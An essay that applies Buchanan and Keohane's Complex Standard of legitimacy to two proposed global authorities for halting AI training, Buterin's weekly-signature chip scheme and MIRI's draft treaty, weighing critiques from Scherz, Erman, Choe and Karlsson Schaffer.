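# The Complex Standard of Legitimacy Applied to a Global AI Compute Halt Authority

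## What a halt authority would be, and what legitimacy means

A halt authority is a proposed international body that would have the power to stop the training of artificial intelligence (AI) systems worldwide. No such body exists, but two published designs are detailed enough to examine. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a scheme of weekly signatures in January 2025, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published an example treaty in November 2025. Either body would give orders to companies and governments that might disagree and lose a great deal by obeying. Whether it would have the right to give those orders is a question about its legitimacy.

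In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a test of legitimacy called the Complex Standard. It combines the ongoing consent of democratic states, three substantive criteria, and openness to challenge from outside. They wrote it with bodies like the World Trade Organization in mind, and a halt authority would be a more unusual institution.

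### Training, FLOP and chips

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They set up a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and feed it enormous quantities of text or other data while an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights towards values that give better results. Training usually begins with a long run on general data (pre-training), after which developers adjust the system for particular tasks or ways of behaving (post-training). Using the finished system is called inference.

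A model's weights are a file, and once a developer has released that file publicly, nobody can recall it. This is why the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), puts the stopping point before a dangerous system exists. If someone has already trained a system that can do catastrophic harm just by running, a halt authority must also police every use of it, which requires far more intrusive controls.

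Each small adjustment to the weights takes arithmetic. One arithmetic operation by a computer is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and the total number of them in a training run measures the run's size. The H100, an Nvidia chip that Scher and colleagues use as their yardstick, performs about 10^15 operations a second under favourable conditions. A run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore take one H100 about 32 years. Ten thousand of them, sharing the work perfectly, would finish in a little over a day. Developers who want results this year need thousands of chips, in buildings with enough power and cabling to run them.

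A FLOP threshold is a legal limit on that total, used as a proxy for what a system can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training, whereas anyone with the plans for a run can estimate its FLOP. They put the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, and the first was GPT-4.

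Compute becomes a worse proxy for capability over time because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less of it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the requirement falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that requires 10^24 FLOP now would require about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years. If a halt authority never changed its threshold, models trained below it would soon reach the capabilities it was meant to prevent. The authority would have to keep lowering the threshold or restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training. The MIRI draft provides for both.

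AI training needs data, software and skilled people as well as chips. A halt authority would focus on chips mostly because they are physical objects that come from very few places, while software can be copied for free and people can move. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Large collections of chips are also conspicuous. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s' worth of chips is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They also concede that China has a growing supply chain of its own, so chip production may not stay this concentrated.

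*d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) gives a different reason for targeting chips. The quality of AI has depended heavily on computing power through several generations of the technology, so Buterin expects a deep cut in computing power to be effective whatever method comes next. He also criticizes California's vetoed AI bill SB-1047, which used training cost to decide whom it covered. DeepSeek had trained V3 for only $6 million, and newer systems were moving the expense from training to inference. These views are consistent because his scheme stops chips whatever they are doing. The criticism applies more strongly to an authority that relies mainly on limiting training.

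### The right to rule

Buchanan and Keohane use "global governance institution" for a wide range of multilateral bodies, including the WTO, the International Monetary Fund, the UN Security Council, the International Criminal Court and looser networks of judges and regulators. As governments do, these bodies issue rules, publicly attach consequences to keeping or breaking them, and claim the authority to do so. But, unlike governments, they do not try to monopolise force within a territory, and they need states to consent to their design and major actions.

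A halt authority would belong in this group, though it fits imperfectly. Most such institutions can only penalize disobedience, which leaves the state concerned to decide whether to comply. A body that controlled a switch inside the chip could act regardless of that decision. This difference matters for the theory because Buchanan and Keohane deliberately use a modest idea of legitimacy. Philosophers who write about the state often assume that a legitimate ruler may use coercion and that its subjects have a duty to obey every rule. Buchanan and Keohane set that idea aside as too strong for global institutions, because such institutions generally have no coercive power. One could fairly reply that an institution that does have it should meet a higher standard.

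On the modest idea, legitimacy is the right to rule. This means that the institution's officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and that the people subject to the rules have content-independent reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere. A reason is content-independent if it holds whether or not one thinks the particular rule is good. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of a club member who has agreed to follow the rules, and so has a reason to follow even the ones she finds pointless.

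An AI company might be ordered to pause a training run after two months, even though its own engineers have examined the system and think it is harmless. The evidence behind the order might be confidential. If the company stops only when its engineers agree with the order, the halt authority is just an adviser. A legitimate authority's order would give the company a moral reason to stop even when its engineers disagree. That reason need not be overwhelming, since Buchanan and Keohane do not claim that a legitimate institution must be obeyed whatever it orders.

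This discussion concerns legitimacy in the normative sense, meaning whether an institution actually has the right to rule. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has that right, which surveys can measure. The mass protests against the WTO are good evidence that many people reject it, but they do not show whether those people are right. Popularity still matters in practice. Buchanan and Keohane expect multilateral institutions to thrive only where democratic publics regard them as legitimate.

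Legality is also distinct from legitimacy. A treaty among governments that systematically violate their citizens' rights may be legally valid, but Buchanan and Keohane argue that such governments cannot pass on legitimacy they do not have. Conversely, an independent commission concluded in *The Kosovo Report* (2000) that NATO's 1999 bombing campaign against Yugoslavia was illegal but legitimate. The commission was judging one military action, so its verdict is no precedent for institutions, but it shows that lawyers and diplomats have found the distinction useful.

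A legitimate institution does not have to be just, either. An environmental regime might cut air pollution for everyone but put an unfair share of the cost on its poorer members. Those members could call it unjust and still have good reason to stay and press for reform. Buchanan and Keohane separate legitimacy from justice for two reasons. People disagree so much about justice that requiring it in full would leave no institution with enough support to work, and progress towards justice itself needs working institutions. They still hold that an extremely unjust institution is not legitimate.

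Effectiveness is the easiest to confuse with legitimacy when the stakes are high. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has advocated that the United States race to a decisive advantage in AI and then, in Buterin's summary, essentially force China to sign a protocol limiting its machines. If that worked and the number of machines stayed low, China would be complying out of fear, and fear of a stronger rival is not a moral reason to treat its rules as binding. China would also have a strong incentive to cheat once the threat weakened, which is one of the reasons Buchanan and Keohane give for wanting moral support behind an institution.

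Even if every government wanted to avoid catastrophe and agreed that there should be some halt authority, they would still have to decide whether to support a particular one. Self-interest is enough to make drivers follow the rule of the road, because they want a common rule and hardly care which side it picks. But governments that all wanted a halt would still care a good deal about where the threshold fell, who could grant exceptions and who could end the halt.

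### Buterin's signature scheme

Buterin's essay is mainly about "d/acc", his programme for developing defensive and decentralised technologies, such as vaccines and secure software, faster than offensive ones. The critics he found most persuasive, from the AI safety community, told him that this was a fine plan for the next half-century, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. So he asked himself what regulation he would support if the risk were high and the time short.

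His first answer is liability, with courts making people pay for the damage their AI causes. This would start with users and extend to the companies that deploy and develop the systems. He also suggests holding the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks liable, to give everyone a motive to secure their machines. He would turn to hardware only if convinced of the need for something "more 'muscular' than liability rules". He gives no test for when liability has proved too weak. But he admits that it cannot reach militaries and other actors above the law, and he considers militaries the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. On his own premises, the condition for turning to hardware may be closer to being met than its place in the essay suggests.

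The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would build an extra security chip into industrial-scale AI hardware. Once a week, the chip would require three valid digital signatures, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. A digital signature is a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The hardware would run for another week if the chip received all three signatures and stop if any were missing.

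Unusually, the signatures would be device-independent, each approving a week of operation without naming a machine. A data centre in Texas and another in Guizhou would load the same three signatures, so the three bodies would have no practical way to keep one running and not the other. Buterin adds that the hardware could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger, which would presumably prevent the bodies from giving them privately to a favoured operator. He proposes this design because a legal order to shut down tends to acquire exemptions, above all for armed forces, and a signature that names no device can't be used to exempt particular ones.

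Because all three bodies must sign, any one of them can stop the world's industrial AI hardware by withholding its signature, and the other two cannot overrule it. The hardware also stops if a body simply fails to act. This helps if officials dither in an emergency, but it also means that a lost key or a staff strike could cause a shutdown. If each body independently missed one week in a thousand, the hardware would shut down by accident about once every six years.

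The security chip also cannot distinguish a dangerous training run from a hospital's image-reading service, so a halt would stop both if they used this hardware. Consumer devices would be exempt, and Buterin sees the nuisance of fetching a signature every week as a safeguard against anyone extending the scheme to laptops. He thinks the ability to pause would do developers little harm until someone used it.

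The scheme covers only hardware made with the extra chip. Scher and colleagues object to proposals that monitor only new chips because, they argue, the danger comes from the absolute number of chips outside control, even if those become a small share of the total. AI chips typically last a few years, so the gap would close by itself, but a few years is a long time in a field that moves this fast. Buterin calls liability and the pause button temporary stopgaps, since whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. He also doesn't name the three bodies or say on what grounds they might refuse to sign, and these details are most of what the Complex Standard examines.

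### MIRI's coalition draft

Buterin described his scheme in a few paragraphs, while Scher and colleagues wrote fifteen articles of treaty text with a commentary on each. They offer the text as an example for negotiators to redraft, and call many of its numbers guesses. The treaty is meant to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They define artificial superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

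The states that join, led by the United States and China, form a coalition with two bodies. The Executive Council sets policy and the budget and oversees the rest of the organization. Its membership and voting rules affect the consent of democratic states. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General whom the Council appoints, does the daily work of tracking chips, reviewing training runs, coordinating inspections and proposing changes to the technical definitions. The size of a training run determines what its developer may do.

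| Training run | Rule in the coalition draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of models older than the agreement | Ban |

Before a training run in the middle band begins, the Technical Body receives the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The Technical Body can make exceptions, even above 10^24, for work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, unless the Council objects. Buterin designed his scheme so that nobody could grant such exceptions.

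A developer could evade these rules by training in secret, so the draft also limits where chips may be. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s has to move into a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit the training thresholds. Running at a good pace, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP, where training starts to require approval, in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24, where training is banned. The calculation assumes today's algorithms, and the Technical Body would have to revise it as algorithms improve.

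Most of the halting would come from the standing ban, but the draft also gives officials several ways to stop work that was legal when it began. If monitoring turns up "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the Technical Body can pause a run, or a whole class of runs, until it deems them safe to continue. The text defines neither "worrisome" nor the limits of a class, so a broad enough order could in principle stop every run in the approval band. Where inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General may also change the FLOP thresholds immediately, for thirty days, before the Council has to agree. Lowering the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^22 would make every run in the band illegal.

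Under the article on verification, the Technical Body may adopt mechanisms built into chips, including ones that let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely if it cannot verify compliance. The Council need not show that the operator has broken a rule. Where verification falls short in general, the operator must power down the hardware whether or not such mechanisms exist, and inspectors check that it stays off.

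Scher and colleagues accept an outside estimate that on-chip controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, so the authority would at first rely on inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use. If the controls were developed, they would be more precise than Buterin's. The Council could disable one building and leave its neighbour running, and people everywhere could keep using existing models while large-scale training stayed banned. This precision would spare hospitals and chatbots, but it would also let whoever controls the switch choose whose chips to disable. Buterin gave up precision to rule out that choice.

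### The position in December 2026

Nobody has built either design or set up a body with comparable powers. When the draft appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

The United States and China have begun talking about AI, but the measures reported here fall well short of a power to stop a training run. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November. Officials also discussed an emergency mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents. By mid-November it was not yet in operation, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and the two sides were relying largely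 on direct contact between senior officials. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this understanding.

Calls for something stronger have come from inside the industry. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who until 2026 led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, gave a series of lectures in November. He thinks developers should probably slow down now because there isn't yet enough security and governance to slow down later, when it matters (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). In early December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in an essay that there be caps on how far AI may surpass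 humans, to be raised only as safeguards are shown to work. The Russian news site Nakanune.ru covered the essay in *OpenAI призвала ограничить развитие "сверхразумного" ИИ* (2026). They asked for common standards, and OpenAI's own means of stopping models in an emergency work only on its own models.

Both designs would need American cooperation, and the coalition draft would also need American leadership. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and will not allow it (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026).

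## The Complex Standard and its critics

Buchanan and Keohane wrote the Complex Standard for people who accept that some problems call for an international institution but disagree about what justice demands of it. A government that opposes all global regulation doesn't need a test for telling good international bodies from bad ones. The standard is less demanding than most theories of legitimate government, partly because international bodies usually have little power, but a halt authority would have a great deal.

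### From disagreement to a standard

Buchanan and Keohane argue that international institutions make bargaining easier, let governments make credible promises, and provide goods, such as peaceful ways of settling disputes, that no state could provide alone. Institutions can do this only if the states and firms that receive their rules treat them as binding and everyone else at least doesn't interfere. Buchanan and Keohane call settling on a particular institution a higher-order coordination problem and think that judgments about legitimacy can solve it. People who judge an institution legitimate can support it together for moral reasons, even if each of them would have designed it differently. If they judge it illegitimate, they can withhold support until it changes or something better replaces it.

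People need to ask whether an institution is legitimate only if they disagree about how to design it, and they can agree on an answer only if they share some idea of which moral considerations are relevant. Global institutions meet both conditions, but they face deeper disagreement than a democracy does. Citizens who disagree about justice can at least vote as equals, and the world has no comparable procedure. Many global institutions are also so new that nobody can say with confidence which duties of justice belong to them and which to states. A halt authority would raise the same difficulty. Governments might disagree about whether it should only prevent a catastrophe or also ensure that poorer countries benefit from the AI it permits, and no accepted division of labour assigns that second task to anyone.

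The standard therefore has to be easier to meet than justice but harder than mutual advantage. Buchanan and Keohane reject three simpler standards. Under state consent, an institution is legitimate if states created it by the proper legal procedures, but governments that violate their own citizens' rights have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is more plausible, but those governments answer to their own voters, and a global institution also affects many people who live elsewhere. Global democracy would give everyone an equal say, but there is no worldwide public and no political structure through which people could exercise it.

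A coalition led by the United States and China would fare very differently under these standards. China's signature on a halt treaty would count fully under state consent but not at all under democratic consent. Under global democracy, even the signatures of every government would not be enough.

From these failures Buchanan and Keohane derive six requirements, or desiderata, for a better standard:

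1. It must give people who disagree about justice a public basis for supporting the same institutions, in moral reasons they can all recognise.
2. It must keep legitimacy apart from justice without letting extremely unjust institutions pass.
3. It must treat the ongoing consent of democratic states as presumptively necessary but not as sufficient.
4. It must promote the values behind demands for democracy without requiring a global democracy.
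5. It must allow for institutions whose goals, as well as methods, ought to change over time.
6. It must deal with the discretion of officials, whom voters barely control through a long chain of delegation, and with the tendency of democracies to disregard foreigners' interests.

The Complex Standard is their attempt to satisfy all six. It starts with the ongoing consent of democratic states and adds three substantive criteria: minimal moral acceptability (the institution does not persist in serious injustice), comparative benefit (it provides goods that people could not otherwise get, and no acceptable and feasible alternative would do significantly better) and institutional integrity (it shows no pattern of gross disparity between what it does and what it professes). Finally, the institution needs what they call epistemic virtues. It must supply reliable information about itself that outsiders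 can use to challenge its goals and the terms on which it answers for its conduct.

The standard includes this last part because the substantive criteria leave two problems unsolved. Outsiders often cannot find out whether an institution meets those criteria, and even people who knew all the facts might disagree about whether an institution should do more than refrain from violating basic rights. Buchanan and Keohane address both problems by building the conditions for informed challenge into the standard. They think this also serves some democratic values without elections, because an institution that has to justify itself to anyone who asks finds it harder to ignore whole groups of people.

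The standard still needs an argument that an institution meeting it has the right to rule. An institution can reliably provide its benefits only if people coordinate, and they can coordinate without excessive burdens only if they presume that its rules are binding. The benefits therefore give them a reason to comply that doesn't depend on the merits of each rule. Minimal moral acceptability removes the gravest objections that might defeat this reason, and the other conditions add their own moral reasons to comply. The argument applies fairly well to AI developers, since one developer's restraint achieves little unless its rivals also stop. A company that resumed training whenever its own engineers disagreed with the threshold would give every competitor a reason to do the same.

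### Counting principles and a missing criterion

Buchanan and Keohane treat the substantive criteria as presumptive. An institution that fails one of them is presumed illegitimate, but its defenders may be able to rebut the presumption in extraordinary circumstances. They also call the criteria "counting principles", a term from the philosopher John Rawls. The more criteria an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

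This gives only a partial ordering. Suppose someone scores institutions from 0 to 10 on moral acceptability, benefit and integrity, in that order. An institution with (9, 5, 7) has a stronger claim than one with (8, 5, 6), because it does at least as well on everything and better on something. Neither can be ranked against (6, 9, 7), since Buchanan and Keohane assign no weights. The two halt designs may well be impossible to rank for the same reason. Buterin's signatures cannot exempt a favoured operator, which should help the scheme's integrity if it professes to treat everyone alike. MIRI's controls could exempt a hospital, which should help with moral acceptability.

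The Complex Standard also sets no threshold for legitimacy. A claim to legitimacy can be stronger or weaker, but a company that receives an order has to stop or carry on. One response is to say that the stronger the claim, the stronger the reason to comply. A company would then defer to a fairly legitimate authority if its objections were mild, but might not if they were grave. This is less helpful to a government deciding whether to ratify a treaty, because the government needs a yes-or-no answer.

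The 2006 article does not settle the matter either. In one passage, Buchanan and Keohane call institutions legitimate "only if" they do not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. A few pages later, they think it would be excessive to call any of the substantive criteria strictly necessary. The later passage deals with all three criteria together and seems more considered, but a reader could fairly treat human rights as a special case.

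Only the substantive criteria are counting principles. The lack of ongoing consent from democratic states creates a strong presumption of illegitimacy by itself, and so does a persistent refusal to give outsiders the information they need. A halt authority could not make up for missing consent by scoring well on benefit.

A familiar short version of the standard has five items: minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit, institutional integrity, transparency and accountability. It leaves out democratic consent, which Buchanan and Keohane put first in their complete statement of the standard. The omission is easy to make because they discuss consent mainly while explaining why it is insufficient, several pages before they introduce the other criteria. A summary by the philosopher Chong Un Choe (2012), in *Just International Normative Structure*, omits consent and begins with the substantive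 and epistemic conditions. Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, includes consent but argues that Buchanan and Keohane never show it to be necessary.

Keohane himself left out the consent of democratic states a year later. His Berlin lecture *Governance and Legitimacy* (Keohane 2007) adapted the standard to places where the state is weak and listed four criteria: the three substantive ones and "epistemic quality", which covers truthfulness, accountability and transparency. This is only weak evidence that he had changed his mind about consent, because the lecture was mainly about government inside such places, where the consent of democratic states has no obvious role. He did briefly apply the four criteria to global institutions as well.

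The omission would matter for a halt authority. The United States and China could set up a body over the objections of Japan, Germany and India, run it openly and competently, and meet all five items on the short list. Under the complete standard, the body's defenders would still have to explain why it was entitled to give orders in three democracies that had refused it.

### A body that can compel

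Buchanan and Keohane chose their modest idea of legitimacy because global institutions generally lack coercive power. That reason concerns what legitimacy entitles an institution to do, not the criteria it has to meet. Their argument does not show that an institution that meets the Complex Standard may force anyone to comply. A halt authority that met the standard would have the right to order a shutdown, but it would need a further justification to carry out the shutdown itself.

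One reply is that "generally" allows for exceptions, and Buchanan and Keohane's own examples include one, the UN Security Council. It can impose sanctions and authorise war, yet they judge it by the same criteria as the World Trade Organization, so they evidently did not think that coercive power puts an institution outside the standard. But the Council has no army and relies on states to carry out its decisions. Once the hardware was in place, Buterin's three bodies would not need states to enforce a halt, because any of them could stop the machines by doing nothing.

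This ability also weakens the argument for a duty to comply, which relies on the premise that an institution can provide its benefits only if people treat its rules as binding. Hardware that stops without fresh signatures will stop whether or not its owner thinks the signatories have any authority, so the benefits of the halt don't give the owner the usual reason to cooperate.

The scheme would still need other people's support. Legislators would have to require the extra chip, manufacturers would have to install it honestly, and engineers would have to refrain from helping people get around it. The Complex Standard can give these people reasons to support the scheme or not interfere with it. MIRI's coalition draft fits the original argument better, at least in its early years, because it relies on operators to report their plans and on governments to admit inspectors.

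The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, commenting on Keohane's lecture, gave a further reason for judging international institutions leniently. He calls them secondary governments because they depend on national, or primary, governments to implement and enforce their decisions. Since they rarely deal directly with the people affected, the requirements for their legitimacy may be less stringent. Scharpf makes an exception for humanitarian interventions by the UN, NATO or the European Union, which he thinks must meet the standards for primary governments. Disabling a data centre remotely is far less violent than sending troops, but it is similar in the respect that matters to Scharpf, because the institution acts on people without going through a national government.

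Keohane's reasons for leniency toward global institutions would not carry over to a strong halt authority. He is inclined not to apply the criteria too strictly because cooperation is so valuable and because these institutions never commit massive human rights violations themselves. He also thinks they are substantially transparent, mostly because they are too fragmented to keep secrets, and accountable to someone, partly because they are weak. A body with central control over most of the world's AI hardware would be neither fragmented nor weak, and its designers would have to build in the openness that other institutions have more or less by accident.

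The coercion objection shows that the bar should be higher for a halt authority than for the World Trade Organization, but it doesn't show how much higher. Demanding everything that people demand of a state would go too far, because the authority would control one kind of machine, have no prisons and levy no taxes on the public. And if the higher bar included worldwide elections, the standard would require the global democracy that Buchanan and Keohane rejected as unavailable.

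### Standards that rise with power

Buchanan's later work moved towards an answer. *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*, by the political theorist Antoinette Scherz, describes the "metacoordination view" that he developed in 2013 and 2018. On this view, judgments of legitimacy still coordinate support, but they depend on the risks and benefits of empowering a particular institution in particular circumstances. An institution that could do more damage would presumably need better safeguards. Scherz finds the view helpful but incomplete because it doesn't specify which risks count, or risks to whom.

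She answers that the risks are to autonomy. People need personal autonomy to shape their own lives and political autonomy to share control over the rules they live under. Both depend on institutions with the power to make rules, but these institutions also threaten them. The more such power an institution has, the more demanding the standards it must meet.

Scherz also considers a theory that would more easily justify a halt authority run by experts. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate over people if obeying it would help them follow the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgment would. A developer that feared a catastrophe but was caught in a race might well do better by obeying. Scherz objects that this theory cannot explain why fair procedures matter in themselves. In its simple form, an authority that made excellent decisions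 would count as legitimate even if it listened to no one. Defenders of the theory can count fairness among the relevant reasons, but then the theory no longer specifies what legitimacy requires.

Scherz measures an institution's power along four dimensions. Scope is the range of issues on which it can make rules. Domain sensitivity is how much those issues matter in people's lives. Applicability is direct if the rules bind people without first passing through national law, and indirect otherwise. Impact covers the institution's actual effects, including unintended effects and effects on outsiders. An institution has a low level of power if it is at the minimum on all four dimensions, a high level if its rules apply directly and it ranks high on at least one other dimension, and a medium level otherwise.

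| Level of power | Example | Human rights | Accountability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | International Telecommunication Union | Respect them | Consent of democratic states | None required |
| Medium | World Trade Organization | Also take active care that its rules do not undermine them | A way for those affected to contest rules and decisions | Consultation of those affected |
| High | European Union | Also protect them against violations by others | Representation through democratic states | Rights for individuals and states to take part |

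Each level adds to the requirements of the one before. Comparative benefit and broad transparency are preconditions at every level. Broad transparency means that outsiders, as well as official overseers, have access to information.

Buterin's signature scheme would have a narrow scope, since the signatories decide only whether industrial AI hardware runs for another week. But once governments had required the chip, those decisions would take effect without further government action, and a halt on the scale he intends would have an enormous impact, which puts the scheme at the high level. The coalition draft has a much wider scope, covering the size of training runs, the location of chips, and the techniques a developer may use. The coalition would act partly through national governments, but international inspectors would approve individual runs, and the Executive Council might eventually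 switch off chips remotely. Because Scherz classifies institutions by the power they actually have, whatever is written in their documents, the coalition would probably also belong at the high level.

This is awkward for both designs. At the high level, Scherz thinks accountability works best through a voluntary association of democratic states, which can be expected to represent their citizens. A coalition led by the United States and China cannot be such an association while China is not a democracy. Scherz leaves powerful institutions with mixed membership for further discussion, so her theory is least developed for the kind of membership a worldwide halt would need.

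Defenders of a single, modest standard can use one of Scherz's own arguments against her. She complains that fully democratic standards are too demanding to guide anyone if no international institution can meet them. The same complaint applies to her top level if a halt is urgently needed and no possible halt authority can meet that level's standard. In her defence, she does not claim that standards must rise in strict proportion to power. Designers could also reduce the authority's power, for example by having the three bodies publish a finding that a halt was necessary and leaving each state to switch off its own machines. The rules would then apply indirectly, and the institution would drop to the medium level, unless states were politically or economically unable to refuse.

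A weaker halt authority could achieve legitimacy more easily, but it would have more difficulty enforcing a complete halt. It would bring back the exemptions that Buterin sought to avoid by going around national governments.

Even so, a graded standard looks more reasonable for a halt authority than a uniform one. The Complex Standard was lenient in 2006 because of facts about existing institutions that would not be true of a halt authority. It can serve as a minimum, with further requirements for any design in which the authority acts directly on people and firms.

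### Standards that depend on function

The political theorist Eva Erman has argued for a function-sensitive approach, on which the requirements of legitimacy depend on what an institution does, so two equally powerful bodies might have to meet different requirements. Scherz sets purpose aside for most of her argument but accepts that it matters. Her example is courts, which have to be independent to judge cases justly, and this may be a reason to make judges less accountable than other officials.

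A halt authority would perform several functions at once, and requiring the same accountability for all of them would improve how it sets a FLOP threshold but might corrupt how it inspects training runs. Whoever sets the threshold is choosing how much risk and loss other people must bear, which is a good reason to make that person answerable to them. An inspector who checks whether a training run has exceeded the threshold is more like a judge, and pressure from the governments concerned could only make the inspector's findings less reliable.

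The published designs do not separate these functions. Under the coalition draft, the Director-General applies the rules but can also use an emergency power to change the thresholds for a month. The signature scheme merges the functions completely. Buterin sets no grounds for refusing to sign, so a body that refuses decides both what counts as a sufficient danger and that the danger has arrived.

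Buchanan and Keohane deliberately avoided requirements that would suit only some institutions, and their general criteria already take some account of function. They assess benefit by the functions an institution invokes to justify its existence, and integrity by the goals and procedures it has proclaimed. Judging an institution function by function is also risky, because the inspectors might meet the standard for inspectors and the rule-makers the standard for rule-makers without anyone asking whether one organization should have both powers. Scherz regards the accumulation of political power as a threat in its own right. Considering function is most useful for deciding which office should meet which requirement, once one has asked whether the whole body should have so much power.

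### Applying the standard to real disputes

Choe argues in the journal *Public Reason* that Buchanan's accounts of legitimacy are hard to apply. In a 2004 book, Buchanan held that an institution is legitimate if and only if it protects the most basic human rights of those involved, by means that respect those rights. This test is clear, but Choe thinks it is too strict for the world as it is and gives no guidance on how to secure compliance. The 2006 standard is more flexible but draws no clear line. Choe thinks comparative benefit and integrity describe good governance, and that an institution may be legitimate without being especially well governed.

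Choe also thinks the standard includes too little about procedure and enforcement. A moral argument may deserve everyone's agreement without changing anyone's behaviour, as when people agree that recycling is good for the environment but don't recycle. A poor client who borrows from a local American bank is protected by enforceable laws against predatory lending and discrimination, whereas the World Bank lends to poor countries mostly under its own bylaws. Choe would therefore require "good standing" and substantial compliance with just procedures, including impartial review.

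In many countries, a company can go to court if a national regulator withdraws its licence. But if its hardware stopped because one of Buterin's bodies had refused to sign, it is hard to see which court could help. The company also couldn't complain that the body had singled it out, because the refusal would have stopped everyone's hardware.

The charge about good governance has a fairly good answer. If an institution cannot do the job that justifies its existence, or routinely ignores its own procedures, people have little reason to treat its rules as binding. Benefit and integrity are therefore part of the case for its right to rule. Keohane's revision of the standard also partly restores the distinction between legitimacy and good governance. Under his revision, an institution must meet the criteria of minimal moral acceptability and comparative benefit to be legitimate. Integrity and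 epistemic quality remain matters of degree, since every governing institution falls short on them to some extent.

Keohane's examples show how much depends on comparison. He judged that Pakistan's government under Pervez Musharraf, though undemocratic and opaque, might meet the standard because its likely successors were worse. Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe failed because Mugabe had governed much better in earlier years. There is no such evidence for a halt authority. Its benefit depends mostly on the size of the danger it would avert, which people disagree about. If benefit is indispensable to legitimacy, someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away may conclude that the authority is illegitimate, while someone who expects it in three years sees an overwhelming case for it.

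Buchanan and Keohane do assign enforcement to someone. They expect independent groups to monitor institutions and national legislatures to impose sanctions. But they divide the work without specifying a mechanism, and this arrangement would be slow for a body that can stop an industry within a week. A legislature could cut the body's funding or withdraw from the treaty, but it couldn't supply a missing signature. Choe's alternative test, "substantial compliance", is not much more precise, since it permits isolated violations and excludes egregious ones without saying where the difference lies. The complaint about procedure is stronger. The Complex Standard does not directly require an impartial hearing for a party harmed by an institution, and a body with direct power over that party's property ought to provide one.

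Karlsson Schaffer sees a deeper problem with using openness to resolve disagreement. He argues that Buchanan and Keohane repeatedly mistake political disagreement for a lack of knowledge. Suppose two governments both estimate a 5 percent chance that continued training leads to catastrophe within ten years. One wants to halt at once. The other has an ageing population, hopes for new medicines and prefers to take the risk. More information about the authority or its evidence will not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on the facts.

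Buchanan and Keohane distinguish missing facts from moral disagreement, and they hope only that informed deliberation will resolve or at least reduce the disagreement. Those who lose can continue to press for a change in the institution's goals. This answer is reasonable for trade policy but weaker for a halt, because the machines are either running or stopped while the argument continues, so whoever controls them decides the question in the meantime.

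Karlsson Schaffer would rather treat the criteria as a list of desirable but often incompatible values that people must weigh by political judgment. This is close to counting principles without weights. But it also raises the question of whom an institution must justify itself to, which he thinks Buchanan and Keohane neglect. A halt authority might have to justify itself to the governments that joined it, to the companies it stopped, or to everyone who would share the danger, and the same reasons might not satisfy all of them.

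### Judging a body before it exists

The Complex Standard is easiest to apply to institutions with a past. Minimal moral acceptability requires that they not "persist" in serious injustice, integrity concerns a "pattern" of conduct, and consent must be "ongoing". A halt authority that does not yet exist has never violated anyone's rights or broken its own rules, but this is not evidence of legitimacy, because it is true of any institution that does not exist. Yet if a record were necessary for legitimacy, no new institution could have the right to begin. This difficulty is especially acute for Choe's test of good standing, which relies on an institution's history, record, reputation and relationships. A new body could at best borrow these from its founders.

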